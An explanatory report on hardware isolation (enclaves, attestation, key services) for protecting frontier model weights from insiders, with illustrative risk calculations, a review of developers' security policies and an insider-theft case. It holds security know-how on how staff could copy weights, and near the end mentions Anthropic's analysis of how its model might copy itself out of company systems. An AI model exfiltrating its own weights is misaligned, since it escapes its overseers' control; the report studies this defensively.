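# Reducing employees' plaintext access to frontier model weights with hardware isolation

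## What model weights, encryption keys and attested environments are

Hardware isolation is a way for AI developers to secure model weights. The developer keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected area of a computer, and releases the decryption key only after the hardware has shown which program is running in that area. The general technology is called confidential computing. Chip makers and cloud companies built it largely for customers who wanted to rent computers without exposing their data to the computers' owners. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) now have another use for it, because the people best placed to steal a model include some of their own staff. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing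 fourth in importance among possible priorities for AI security.

### Weights, and why a copy is enough

A large language model consists of a long, fixed series of arithmetic operations and a very large set of numbers that those operations use. The layout of the operations is the model's architecture, and the numbers are its weights. Training sets the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines weights as a model's learnable parameters, which encode its core capabilities. OpenAI described them in 2024 as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files" (quoted in The Decoder).

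*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop.

Producing a frontier model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the training data and research that went into them. According to RAND, someone who already has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).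 Many employees have to know the architecture anyway, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

A stolen copy matters so much because the thief can run it without the developer's safeguards. Most of those safeguards, such as filters on prompts and answers, logs of who asked for what, and the power to close an account, are not part of the weights file. Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, which changes the weights themselves, but anyone who holds the weights can weaken this protection with further training. The developer also cannot take the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

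A developer can gather its model weights on a few guarded servers, which makes them easier to defend. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model, which can't be gathered this way because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

The weights sit in several places at once. During training, they occupy the memory of many accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The training software also regularly saves copies, called checkpoints, to storage in case something crashes. The finished model is stored too, and researchers load copies to test it, adapt it or study its internals. When the model is answering users' requests, which is called serving or inference, every group of machines doing this work holds a copy in memory.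 Because customers expect answers at any hour, the developer cannot keep the only copy offline. RAND notes that most uses of the weights do not require anyone, including employees, to be able to read them freely.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a short string of bits, can recover the original. Plaintext weights are weights in readable, unscrambled form. Data needs protection in three states: at rest (in storage), in transit (moving across a network), and in use (in a computer's memory while the processor works on it). By 2022, when the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, published its standard account of the field, *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, protecting data at rest and in transit was already common practice, and protecting data in use was the new problem.

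AI model weights are hard to keep encrypted while the model is running. The computer multiplies the weights by numbers derived from the user's prompt, layer after layer, and it needs the true values to do so. Properly encrypted weights look like random noise, so multiplying them would give useless results. An ordinary server therefore decrypts the whole model and keeps it readable in memory for as long as the service runs. An administrator with full control of that server can, with some effort, recover the model from memory, even if the discs and network connections are encrypted.

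Homomorphic encryption, a branch of cryptography, offers a way around this. It allows a computer to calculate on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result without decrypting it. If it were fast enough, nobody would have to decrypt a model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not mature enough for the scale and performance that AI inference demands. The Confidential Computing Consortium rates its speed as low, against medium to high for hardware isolation, and notes that homomorphic encryption alone gives no assurance that the computer ran the correct program. So for now a large model has to exist in plaintext somewhere, and developers have to choose where.

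### Enclaves, measurement, attestation and the key service

Confidential computing confines the plaintext to a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, an area isolated by the processor whose memory even the machine's administrators cannot read. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, the processor fetches encrypted data from the memory chips and decrypts it with a key specific to that enclave. The program inside the enclave works on the readable data, and the processor encrypts whatever leaves the enclave before it goes back into memory. The hardware holds the key, and no software can read it, not even the operating system. The processor also disables debugging tools inside the enclave, since a programmer could otherwise use them to pause the program and inspect its data.

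Some enclaves, such as those of Intel's SGX, enclose a single program. Others, such as those of AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, enclose a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. ANSSI notes that single-program enclaves contain less code for reviewers to check, while virtual-machine enclaves run existing software without changes. The amount of code matters for staff access because any code inside the enclave could be badly or maliciously written.

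The developer cannot build the decryption key into the enclave's program, because the program is not secret and anyone with a copy could extract the key. The enclave must instead receive the key after it starts, once something has checked that it is the right enclave.

A hypothetical laboratory has one finished model, stored as a two-terabyte encrypted file. Its engineers write a small program, the loader, that decrypts the weights, runs the model on incoming prompts and sends back the answers. They then compute a cryptographic hash of the loader and its settings, which is called the enclave's measurement. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and changing a single character of the loader produces a completely different one.

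The laboratory keeps the decryption key in a key management system (KMS), a service that stores keys and controls who or what can use them. The KMS is set to release this key only to an enclave whose measurement matches the loader's. When a server starts the loader in an enclave, the hardware measures the loader again and signs the result with a key built into the chip and certified by the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation. The KMS checks the signature and the measurement and, if both are correct, sends the decryption key to the enclave, encrypted so that only that enclave can read it.

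Suppose one of the laboratory's server administrators tries to steal the model. He can copy the two-terabyte encrypted file, but he can't read it without the key. If he dumps the server's memory, he will find that encrypted too. He can also change the loader to write the plaintext weights to disc and run it in a genuine enclave, but the hardware will then report a different measurement and the KMS will withhold the key.

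He fails because he is only a server administrator. A colleague who could slip the same change into the loader before the laboratory approved it would succeed, because attestation identifies the code but doesn't establish that it is safe. A colleague who could edit the KMS's rule would also succeed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that, with a KMS, decrypting a model depends on authorisation under the policy rather than knowledge of the key. The power to read the weights therefore shifts to people who can change the policy or the code before it is approved.

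### Extending the boundary to the accelerator

Enclaves began on the central processor, the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's operating system. Large models run mostly on accelerators, which are separate devices with their own memory. An enclave that covered only the processor would leave the weights unprotected once they were sent to an accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to close this gap.

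The first is native support, where the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In one version, the key goes straight to the accelerator, and the rest of the machine passes along encrypted data that it cannot read. In the other, an enclave on the processor decrypts the weights, then re-encrypts them and sends them to the accelerator, so there are two protected areas connected by an encrypted channel. NVIDIA introduced native support with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100 (*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025).

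The second way is to attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's enclave and use hardware controls to stop anything outside the enclave from reaching the accelerator. The weights travel from processor to accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this approach is not completely secure.

It is nonetheless close to what Anthropic was building in mid-2025. Not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, so the company was working on a small trusted loader that would run in a separate virtual machine, according to its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025). The rest of the serving software would run outside that machine and be unable to see decrypted data. There was not yet a well-established way to share encrypted memory between a host computer and an accelerator. In the meantime, Anthropic would rely on its compute providers to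 secure the data centres and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, so some of the people who could get at the weights would work for another company.

Frontier models are also harder to protect because they don't fit on one accelerator, and the pieces have to exchange data constantly. On servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA offers a protected mode that covers all eight but leaves the links between them unencrypted to preserve speed. According to NVIDIA, the later Blackwell generation encrypts those links for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the company's newest design, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as a full rack of equipment that forms a single protected domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections among them. VentureBeat reports that the NVL72 was announced at the CES trade show in January 2026 and calls it the first platform to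 protect a whole rack this way. NVIDIA also claims that protected systems reach up to 98% of normal performance. These are a vendor's claims about its own products, but if they are accurate, hardware limitations are becoming a weaker reason to leave a served model in plaintext.

### An owner shut out of its own weights

Confidential computing usually involves parties that distrust one another. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) lists three for an AI service: the model's owner, the user with sensitive data and the cloud provider that runs the machines. The enclave keeps the provider's administrators from accessing the other two parties' secrets. The model's owner benefits from this arrangement. It writes or audits the loader and controls the KMS, and the people it wants to keep out work for another company.

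Here the people to keep out are the owner's own employees. The technology allows this. The Confidential Computing Consortium does not restrict its definition to the cloud, and it counts system administrators and even the infrastructure's owner among those whom an enclave may exclude. ANSSI includes a rogue employee among its examples of hostile administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that, for models with dangerous capabilities, an owner may want to isolate the weights from the very start of training, so that they are "not directly accessible even to the model owner itself." They tie this to the top two of RAND's five security levels, which describe defences against leading state-backed hackers, but they do not work it out in detail because their paper covers only inference. Gekker and colleagues observe that current efforts in confidential computing generally concentrate on inference,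 although training handles equally sensitive material.

When a cloud customer uses this technology with a cloud provider, duties are already separated because two companies with different interests hold different parts of the system. A laboratory using it internally does not start with that separation. It employs the people who run the servers, write the loader, build it and administer the KMS, and one person may do two of these jobs. The processor can keep the plaintext from the server administrator, but only the laboratory can keep it from the others.

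ANSSI considers confidential computing insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks on shared infrastructure, and advises users worried about such attacks to move to dedicated machines in a controlled building. This is sound advice for a laboratory worried about its cloud provider, but it helps less against the laboratory's own data-centre staff, who would have physical access to those machines.

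Hardware isolation is therefore meant to protect against insiders by reducing the number of employees who can copy a laboratory's plaintext weights. Moving the weights into enclaves should lower that number, but not to zero, and the employees who can still copy them may hold quite different jobs from those who no longer can.

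## Which employees can copy weights, and how to count them

To count the people an enclave shuts out, suppose that 500 people at the hypothetical laboratory work on or near its two-terabyte model: 400 researchers and engineers, 60 host and cluster administrators, 20 storage administrators, 8 key administrators and 12 people who build the software. These numbers are invented, and nobody holds two of the jobs. Suppose too that the laboratory has no enclaves yet and runs the model on ordinary servers. The laboratory lists 400 people as having permission to read the weights, but all 500 can copy them.

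### How each job leads to the plaintext

Researchers and engineers can copy the weights most easily. The laboratory has given them read permission for their work, and the storage system decrypts the weights for any account with that permission, so they can copy the model like any other large file. They may have a good reason to do so. RAND (2024) says that a company at the second of its five security levels may have untracked copies on its internal network because researchers have moved the weights to a separate server to use them.

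An administrator of a single server, or host, can recover the decrypted model from the server's memory. The administrators of a cluster, a large group of servers that share work, control the software that assigns the work. One of them can start a job under a researcher's name, which gives the job the researcher's read access to the weights.

Storage administrators can copy the weights even when the model isn't running. They manage file permissions and backups, so one of them can give his own account read access, and the storage system will decrypt the files when he reads them. Key administrators decide which accounts may use the decryption key. One of them can authorise her own account, but she also needs the encrypted file, which a laboratory has less reason to guard closely.

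The build staff turn the engineers' source code into the programs that the servers run. A member of the build staff could add a few lines to a program that appear nowhere in the source. Those lines would have the same access as the program, which includes the plaintext weights if the program serves the model.

A real laboratory would need to count more people. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes contractors with privileged access among possible insiders. The list may also need to include the cloud provider's engineers and help-desk employees who can reset a researcher's login and then use it.

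### Permission, ability and collusion

The invented laboratory's access list misses 100 people who could in practice copy the weights, because it records only formal permission. RAND's second level already uses a broader definition of sensitive access, which covers direct access to the weights, access to code that can reach them, and access to code or configuration files that affect the system's security.

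The US government definitions of an insider collected in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) cover access to buildings, equipment and people as well as computer accounts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also includes an insider's "special understanding" of an organisation. An engineer who set up the backups two years ago and remembers where an unencrypted copy went has that understanding, even if he has since lost every permission. The paper's concern is that organisations increasingly give AI models authorised access too, so a laboratory whose coding agents run under researchers' accounts needs to count those agents as well as people.

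Employees can also have permission to use the weights without being able to copy them. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, pointed out in a podcast interview (*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that in a sense every user of a public chatbot has access to the weights, because the user can ask the model questions and get answers. But that interface is too narrow for an ordinary user to take the weights through it. An employee who works through a similarly narrow permitted interface should not count as someone who can copy the model, provided the interface is as restrictive as its designers think.

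The useful number is how many people could obtain a working copy of the weights, and it also matters whether each of them could do it alone. In the invented laboratory, all 500 can. Suppose the laboratory changed its storage system so that storage administrators could obtain only the encrypted file, and cut off key administrators from storage altogether. None of those 28 people could then copy the model alone. A storage administrator and a key administrator could still do it together, and there are 160 such pairs (20 times 8), but the two would have to find each other and agree.

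### From a headcount to a probability

A simple formula converts the count into a risk. Let *p* be the chance that a given person becomes compromised within a certain period, say a year. Compromised here covers someone who decides to steal the weights, someone whom an outsider coerces, and someone whose account an outsider hijacks. The chance that this person stays sound is 1 − *p*. If people's fates are independent, the chance that all *n* of them stay sound is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance *P* of at least one compromised person is whatever remains:

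*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.001, a number chosen only for illustration, then *P* for 500 people is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39.4%.

Suppose the laboratory now installs enclaves that work as intended. The 60 host and cluster administrators and the 20 storage administrators can no longer access the plaintext. If nothing else changes, 420 people can still copy the weights, because the researchers still have read permission and the key administrators and build staff still control what the enclave trusts. *P* therefore falls only to 34.3%.

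Suppose the laboratory then moves most of its researchers to permitted interfaces. Thirty researchers keep temporary plaintext access for work that needs it. Fifteen engineers from the original 400 write the code that runs inside the enclave, so they can still reach the weights through that code. With the key administrators and build staff, the count is 65 and *P* is 6.3%.

| Who can copy the weights (invented numbers) | Ordinary servers | Enclaves only | Enclaves and permitted interfaces |
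|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers with plaintext access | 400 | 400 | 30 |
| Authors of enclave code | among the 400 | among the 400 | 15 |
| Host and cluster administrators | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage administrators | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Key administrators | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Build staff | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 500 | 420 | 65 |
| *P*, with *p* = 0.001 | 39.4% | 34.3% | 6.3% |

Most of the reduction in *P* comes from ending researchers' plaintext access. The enclaves alone account for 5 of the 33 percentage points between the first column and the last. The order of the two steps makes little difference. If the laboratory first moved the same 355 researchers and engineers off plaintext and left its servers as they were, 145 people could copy the weights and *P* would be 13.5%. Adding the enclaves would then lower *P* to 6.3%.

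RAND's third security level, which is meant to stop insiders, includes restricted interfaces and limits on the number of people with access. Confidential computing appears at the fourth level. A laboratory that bought the hardware but left its researchers' permissions unchanged would get only the smaller part of the improvement.

The formula also shows how much the risk falls when a theft needs two people. The chance that at least one of the 28 storage and key administrators is compromised is 2.8%. The chance that at least one storage administrator and at least one key administrator are both compromised is about 0.016%, or one in 6,000. That figure assumes that compromises are independent and that nobody tricks an honest administrator into helping.

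### Where the formula misleads

If *P* is 6.3%, the chance of theft is lower, because a compromised employee still has to get terabytes of data out of the building or across the network without anyone noticing, and some will fail or back out.

The risk also grows over time. If *p* is one in a thousand per year and the hypothetical laboratory keeps 65 people in these roles, the chance of at least one compromise over five years is 27.8%. Replacing someone adds a former employee who may remember how the system works.

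*p* will differ between jobs. A foreign intelligence service would probably rather recruit a key administrator than a randomly chosen researcher. If each of the 8 key administrators had a *p* of 0.01 and the other 57 people stayed at 0.001, the total would double to 12.8%, and the administrators would contribute more than half of it. A laboratory that counts only how many people have access could therefore overestimate the benefit of removing 400 low-risk people while the few high-risk people keep their access.

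Shortening the list may raise *p*, because an attacker with fewer people to choose from can spend more effort on each. But *p* would have to rise almost eightfold, to about 1 in 130, before the 65 were as risky as the original 500. The laboratory can also examine 65 people more closely than 500, which makes it easier to carry out the extensive screening that RAND's third level calls for every six months for everyone with access to the weights.

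The weakest assumption is that accounts are compromised independently of each other. One break-in at the company that handles the laboratory's logins could compromise every account at once, and that is about as likely with 65 accounts as with 500. Reducing the number of employees with access helps most against threats that involve one person at a time, such as bribery, blackmail and private grievance.

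### How likely is one compromise?

Nobody has good data on *p*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it evidently does not count the Meta and Mistral leaks as theft. This is weak reassurance, because RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of never became public.

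Expert opinion is the main alternative. RAND interviewed 32 people for its 2024 study. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The rest were government security specialists, industry security experts, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The interviewees generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that companies should put significant effort into reducing it. RAND calls this concern "an emerging point of consensus".

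The study also scored 38 methods of attack from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for five kinds of attacker. RAND gave bribery and extortion the same scores:

| Attacker | Bribery or persuasion | Extortion | Planting a job candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual professional hackers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Leading state-backed groups | 4 | 4 | 3 |
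| Top states' highest-priority operations | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The score for bribery and extortion rises from 1 to 4 when the attacker is an organised criminal group. Only states can realistically plant a candidate, which means training someone to win a job at the company and steal from inside. The study also gives the criminal and insider group a 5 for expanding illegitimate access, for example by turning an ordinary account into an administrator's. This is another reason not to trust a list of formal permissions, although the score describes the group's most capable member, and a typical unhappy employee may be much less capable.

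None of these scores can be used as *p*. They are rough averages of opinion, and RAND says that answers about bribery and similar methods varied widely. The scores are for a victim with only basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. Each score also applies to one operation against a whole company, and such an operation may approach a dozen employees before one agrees.

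Nevo was willing to put a number on it. He argued that no chief executive of a frontier laboratory has 50 employees whom he trusts, with at least 98% confidence, not to steal the weights. Suppose there were 50 such people, and all of them could read the weights in full. By the same formula, with *p* at 0.02, the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. His 2% is an illustration rather than a measurement, and he attached no time period to it, but it is 20 times the invented figure used above. The choice changes the answer a great deal:

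| *p* | 500 people | 65 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 39.4% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 48.0% | 18.2% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 73.1% | 33.2% |

### The dispute over the low tens

RAND's interviewees agreed that insiders matter but disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts this number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut would not be necessary, feasible or justified.

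Nevo favoured large cuts in the number of people with access. In August 2024 he said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the laboratories he thought took security most seriously, and that this was far too many. He said an attacker's chance of recruiting an insider depends on how many people have access, since no attacker can reach everyone. He also thought employers overrate their staff's loyalty, because a capable recruiter appeals to people's values rather than asking them to betray them. For example, the recruiter finds an employee who believes everyone should be free to use AI, and claims to represent an organisation working towards that.

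The opponents' claim that deep cuts are unnecessary holds if *p* is very low. If *p* is one in ten thousand, *P* is below 5% even with 500 people, and a laboratory might do better to focus on outside hackers. Nevo conceded much of the opponents' case on feasibility, saying that laboratories do in some sense need hundreds of people with access, including the developers who build models and their infrastructure and the researchers who study how models work internally. On whether a cut is justified, RAND reports that, at its two highest levels, experts disagreed most about measures expected to do serious harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

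At Nevo's 2%, however, limiting access to the low tens is not enough. Twenty people would still give about a one-in-three chance of a compromise, and getting *P* below 10% would require limiting access to five. His figure supports ensuring that nobody acting alone can copy the weights, more than it supports any particular headcount. He and RAND both favour hardened interfaces, which would let hundreds of people keep using the weights while few or none could copy them.

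RAND's benchmark for its third level allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Up to 20 may make copies, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. In total, the benchmark allows between 100 and 170 people some form of flexible access, depending on how much the groups overlap, and only the copying limit is in the low tens. RAND offers the benchmark as a rough calibration rather than a standard.

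Later work has added little to the public argument. Gekker and colleagues, in 2026, still cite RAND's 2024 study for the advice to reduce the number of authorised staff. Developers may have a good reason to keep actual headcounts private. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers give their evidence on insider defences mainly to regulators, in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit the details.

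A published headcount would also need to define who counts as having access. RAND's three limits apply to people who use the weights. For people who edit the interface's code, the same benchmark requires a second person's approval and a security review, but doesn't limit how many there can be. After its reforms, the invented laboratory has 30 people with permission to read the weights, close to what the stricter experts wanted. Another 35 could still reach the weights through the enclave's code, the keys or the builds, so the count is 65 if it includes everyone able to reach them.

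## What developers say about staff access, and what insider cases show

Anthropic's main security standard excludes from the threats it covers any employee who can access, or request access to, the machines that run the weights. Other developers have published less about insider security. The known cases of theft and leaking mostly involve documents or outside recipients rather than staff who copied a frontier model.

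### Anthropic's basic and sophisticated insiders

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its main worry was that people with only basic scientific training might use such a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security half of ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "basic insiders" among these attackers. It excludes sophisticated insiders, insiders compromised by a state, and the most capable state hackers.

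Anthropic classifies insiders as basic or sophisticated by their access to systems that process model weights, not by their skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access, while a basic insider has neither kind of access. A skilled hacker in the finance department who lacks this access is therefore a basic insider.

In the hypothetical laboratory, before any reforms, at least 460 of the 500 people who could copy the weights would count as sophisticated insiders, namely the 400 researchers and engineers and the 60 administrators who run the servers. A developer whose standard excludes sophisticated insiders promises good protection mainly against employees who would have to break in to reach the weights.

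Anthropic still applies controls to the people it treats as out of scope. An employee who needs the weights must get a second person to approve access for a limited period, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy the weights out in bulk. But replacing standing access with access on request doesn't shrink the excluded group, because anyone who can request access still counts as sophisticated.

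The definition also fits badly with enclaves. Here is how it would sort the invented laboratory's staff after the laboratory has installed enclaves and moved most researchers to permitted interfaces:

| Staff after the reforms (invented numbers) | Number | Can copy the weights? | Anthropic's label, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with temporary plaintext access | 30 | Yes | Sophisticated |
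| Researchers and engineers on permitted interfaces | 355 | No | Sophisticated if they can request access, otherwise basic |
| Authors of enclave code | 15 | Yes | Basic, unless they can also request access |
| Host and cluster administrators | 60 | No | Sophisticated |
| Storage administrators | 20 | No | Probably basic |
| Key administrators | 8 | Yes | Probably basic |
| Build staff | 12 | Yes | Probably basic |

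The 60 server administrators stay out of scope even though the enclaves prevent them from reading the plaintext weights. Of the 65 people who can still copy the model, 35 would count as basic insiders, because they work on keys or code and may never log in to a machine that runs it. Anthropic may not apply its definition this literally, but a definition based on access to systems will give odd results once hardware prevents the people who run a machine from reading its memory.

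Anthropic broadened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. Before then, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) describes the change in its history of the policy as a minor revision to a footnote.

Anthropic says it leaves out some attackers because the model wouldn't add much to what they can already do. This makes sense for a state weapons programme, but less so for an employee with a grievance, who could post the weights online, where the amateurs ASL-3 is meant to stop could download them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) left protection against theft by state-level attackers to a fourth level, whose details the company had not yet published.

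Anthropic's earlier plans were in some ways better suited to reducing the number of people with access to the weights. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of intended safeguards, which included research tools "without direct access to model weights" and an end to persistent, high-privilege access. In the invented laboratory, moving researchers to such tools produced most of the fall in risk.

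### The argument over cloud companies' staff

The footnote later caused a public argument on an online forum, around the time that Microsoft joined Amazon and Google in hosting Claude. A critic pointed out that Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams under ASL-3, and that three of the world's largest companies now had copies of Claude's weights in their own data centres. He argued that an espionage team at one of these companies could get unlimited physical access to the machines with an executive's backing, and that a competent team could then read the weights from memory. He cited the design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic as a sign that ordinary data centres lack the defences to prevent this. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

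He thought a theft was unlikely, putting the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He said his real concern was whether the policy meant anything.

A senior member of Anthropic's security staff replied that ASL-3 protections cover every environment in which the company deploys its models, including clouds, and that he couldn't discuss particular partners. He and a colleague also pointed to the May 2025 footnote. They said the critic's scenario was out of scope because it involved sophisticated insiders. The colleague used a common security definition of an insider as anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them.

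The critic replied that the policy's list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own people. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. The colleague doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and thought most of those excluded worked at Anthropic.

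The colleague then partly conceded the point. He had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights, and he didn't know why the footnote referred to systems that process them. On that reading, a data-centre technician who can touch the machines but isn't authorised to access the weights is back in scope. His impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against such people, but he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

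The critic had the stronger argument about the wording. Whether Anthropic had actually broken its promise depends on whether a cloud company's staff could extract the weights, and nobody settled that. Another participant argued that well-built cloud systems give no operator, however senior, access to customers' data. He cited Amazon's Nitro system, in which outside auditors had found no gaps. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating security protections.

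Another objection concerned criminals, whom the standard does cover. They commonly break in by hijacking an employee's account, so the promise to stop them is hard to keep if the exclusion covers a large share of the technical staff. Read strictly, the standard requires Anthropic to stop a gang that is using a researcher's account but not the researcher herself. In practice, the same controls have to deal with both, because both use the same login.

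### What Anthropic has published in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old version committed the company to specific levels of protection. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own.

The strongest language on insiders is now among the recommendations in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July. It applies to AI that could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. A developer with such a system should be able to argue that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. The controls should bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", along with the most privileged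 technical staff.

This would again cover the people the 2025 footnote excluded. Besides theft, it would cover an employee who misuses an internal version of the model that has fewer restrictions than the public one, or who alters the model without permission. Anthropic expects that developers would need security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level, which includes confidential computing, to protect against thieves in general.

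Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold puts more weight on monitoring insiders. The company aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. Logs may deter a thief or help catch one in the act, but they can't retrieve a copy of the weights that has already been stolen. In August 2026, Anthropic's offline monitoring, which checks records after the event, still did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters.

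The plan also includes ambitious "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic reported in April 2026 that those projects had started.

The new policy also requires regular risk reports. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers the company's activities up to February. Its executive summary lists controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, but does not give the number of employees with access. The report covers the model as a possible insider in far more detail. Anthropic was using Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and data generation, sometimes with no human operator, and analysed how a model might copy itself out of the company's systems. It rated the overall risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible".

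Anthropic redacts parts of these reports before publishing them. Under the policy, at least 200 employees receive the full text. This helps staff challenge the company's conclusions, but it also shows them whatever the report says about defences against insiders.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that collecting data, training a model and refining it afterwards take the work of many teams, which "results in many people with access to the model weights". The paper's main remedy is least privilege, which gives access only to people who need the weights, and only for as long as they need them. A dedicated team monitors who has access and how each person uses it, looking for anomalies and for permissions it can withdraw. Programs that use the model should reach it through a narrow interface.

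Google DeepMind also accepts that insiders can get around some of these measures, and it presents enclaves as the answer. It writes that an enclave could, in principle, protect a model from the start of training through to everyday use. It expects serving to be the easier case, because enclaves for training would require larger changes to infrastructure and make models harder to debug. This suggests that researchers would be among the last to lose plaintext access. The paper doesn't claim that Google already trains its models this way, and it gives no headcount.

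In June 2024, OpenAI said that access to storage holding sensitive research weights required approval from more than one person, and that a central service handled requests for temporary, limited permissions. This account covered only formal permission. A month earlier, the company had proposed that the industry develop accelerators that could prove their identity before receiving a decryption key, so that the weights would stay encrypted until they reached an authorised chip.

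Under Meta's February 2025 frontier framework, access to a model depends on how risky Meta judges it to be. If the risk is high, Meta limits access to a core research team. If the risk is critical, it stops development and limits access to a small number of experts. This commits Meta to reducing access, but only after it has judged the risk to be high or critical, by which time many people may have worked on the model.

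xAI's framework of August 2025 sets its goal by attacker, as Anthropic's standard does. The company stated that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. An employee who steals for personal gain fits that description, but one whom a foreign government has recruited probably doesn't.

These documents describe intentions and procedures, and a laboratory's daily practice may lag behind them. In a conference talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on RAND's fifth security level, said that weights were still sometimes on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing RAND's second level and moving into the third, while a few very advanced ones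 were doing some work at the fourth and some others were well behind. She stressed that none of this was public and that the estimate was her own. If she was right about the laptops, those laboratories had a more basic problem than enclaves can solve, because an enclave on a server does not protect a plaintext copy elsewhere.

### Engineers who took documents

The best-known insider case at a frontier developer is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. US prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He took confidential files about the chips, machines and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models, but no model weights.

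Ding had access to the material through his job. According to the first indictment, he uploaded more than 500 files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. He avoided detection by pasting the contents into a notes application on his company laptop and turning the notes into PDF files before uploading them. Google found the uploads in late December 2023, when it searched his network activity after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. This was almost eight months after the last upload and 19 months after the first.

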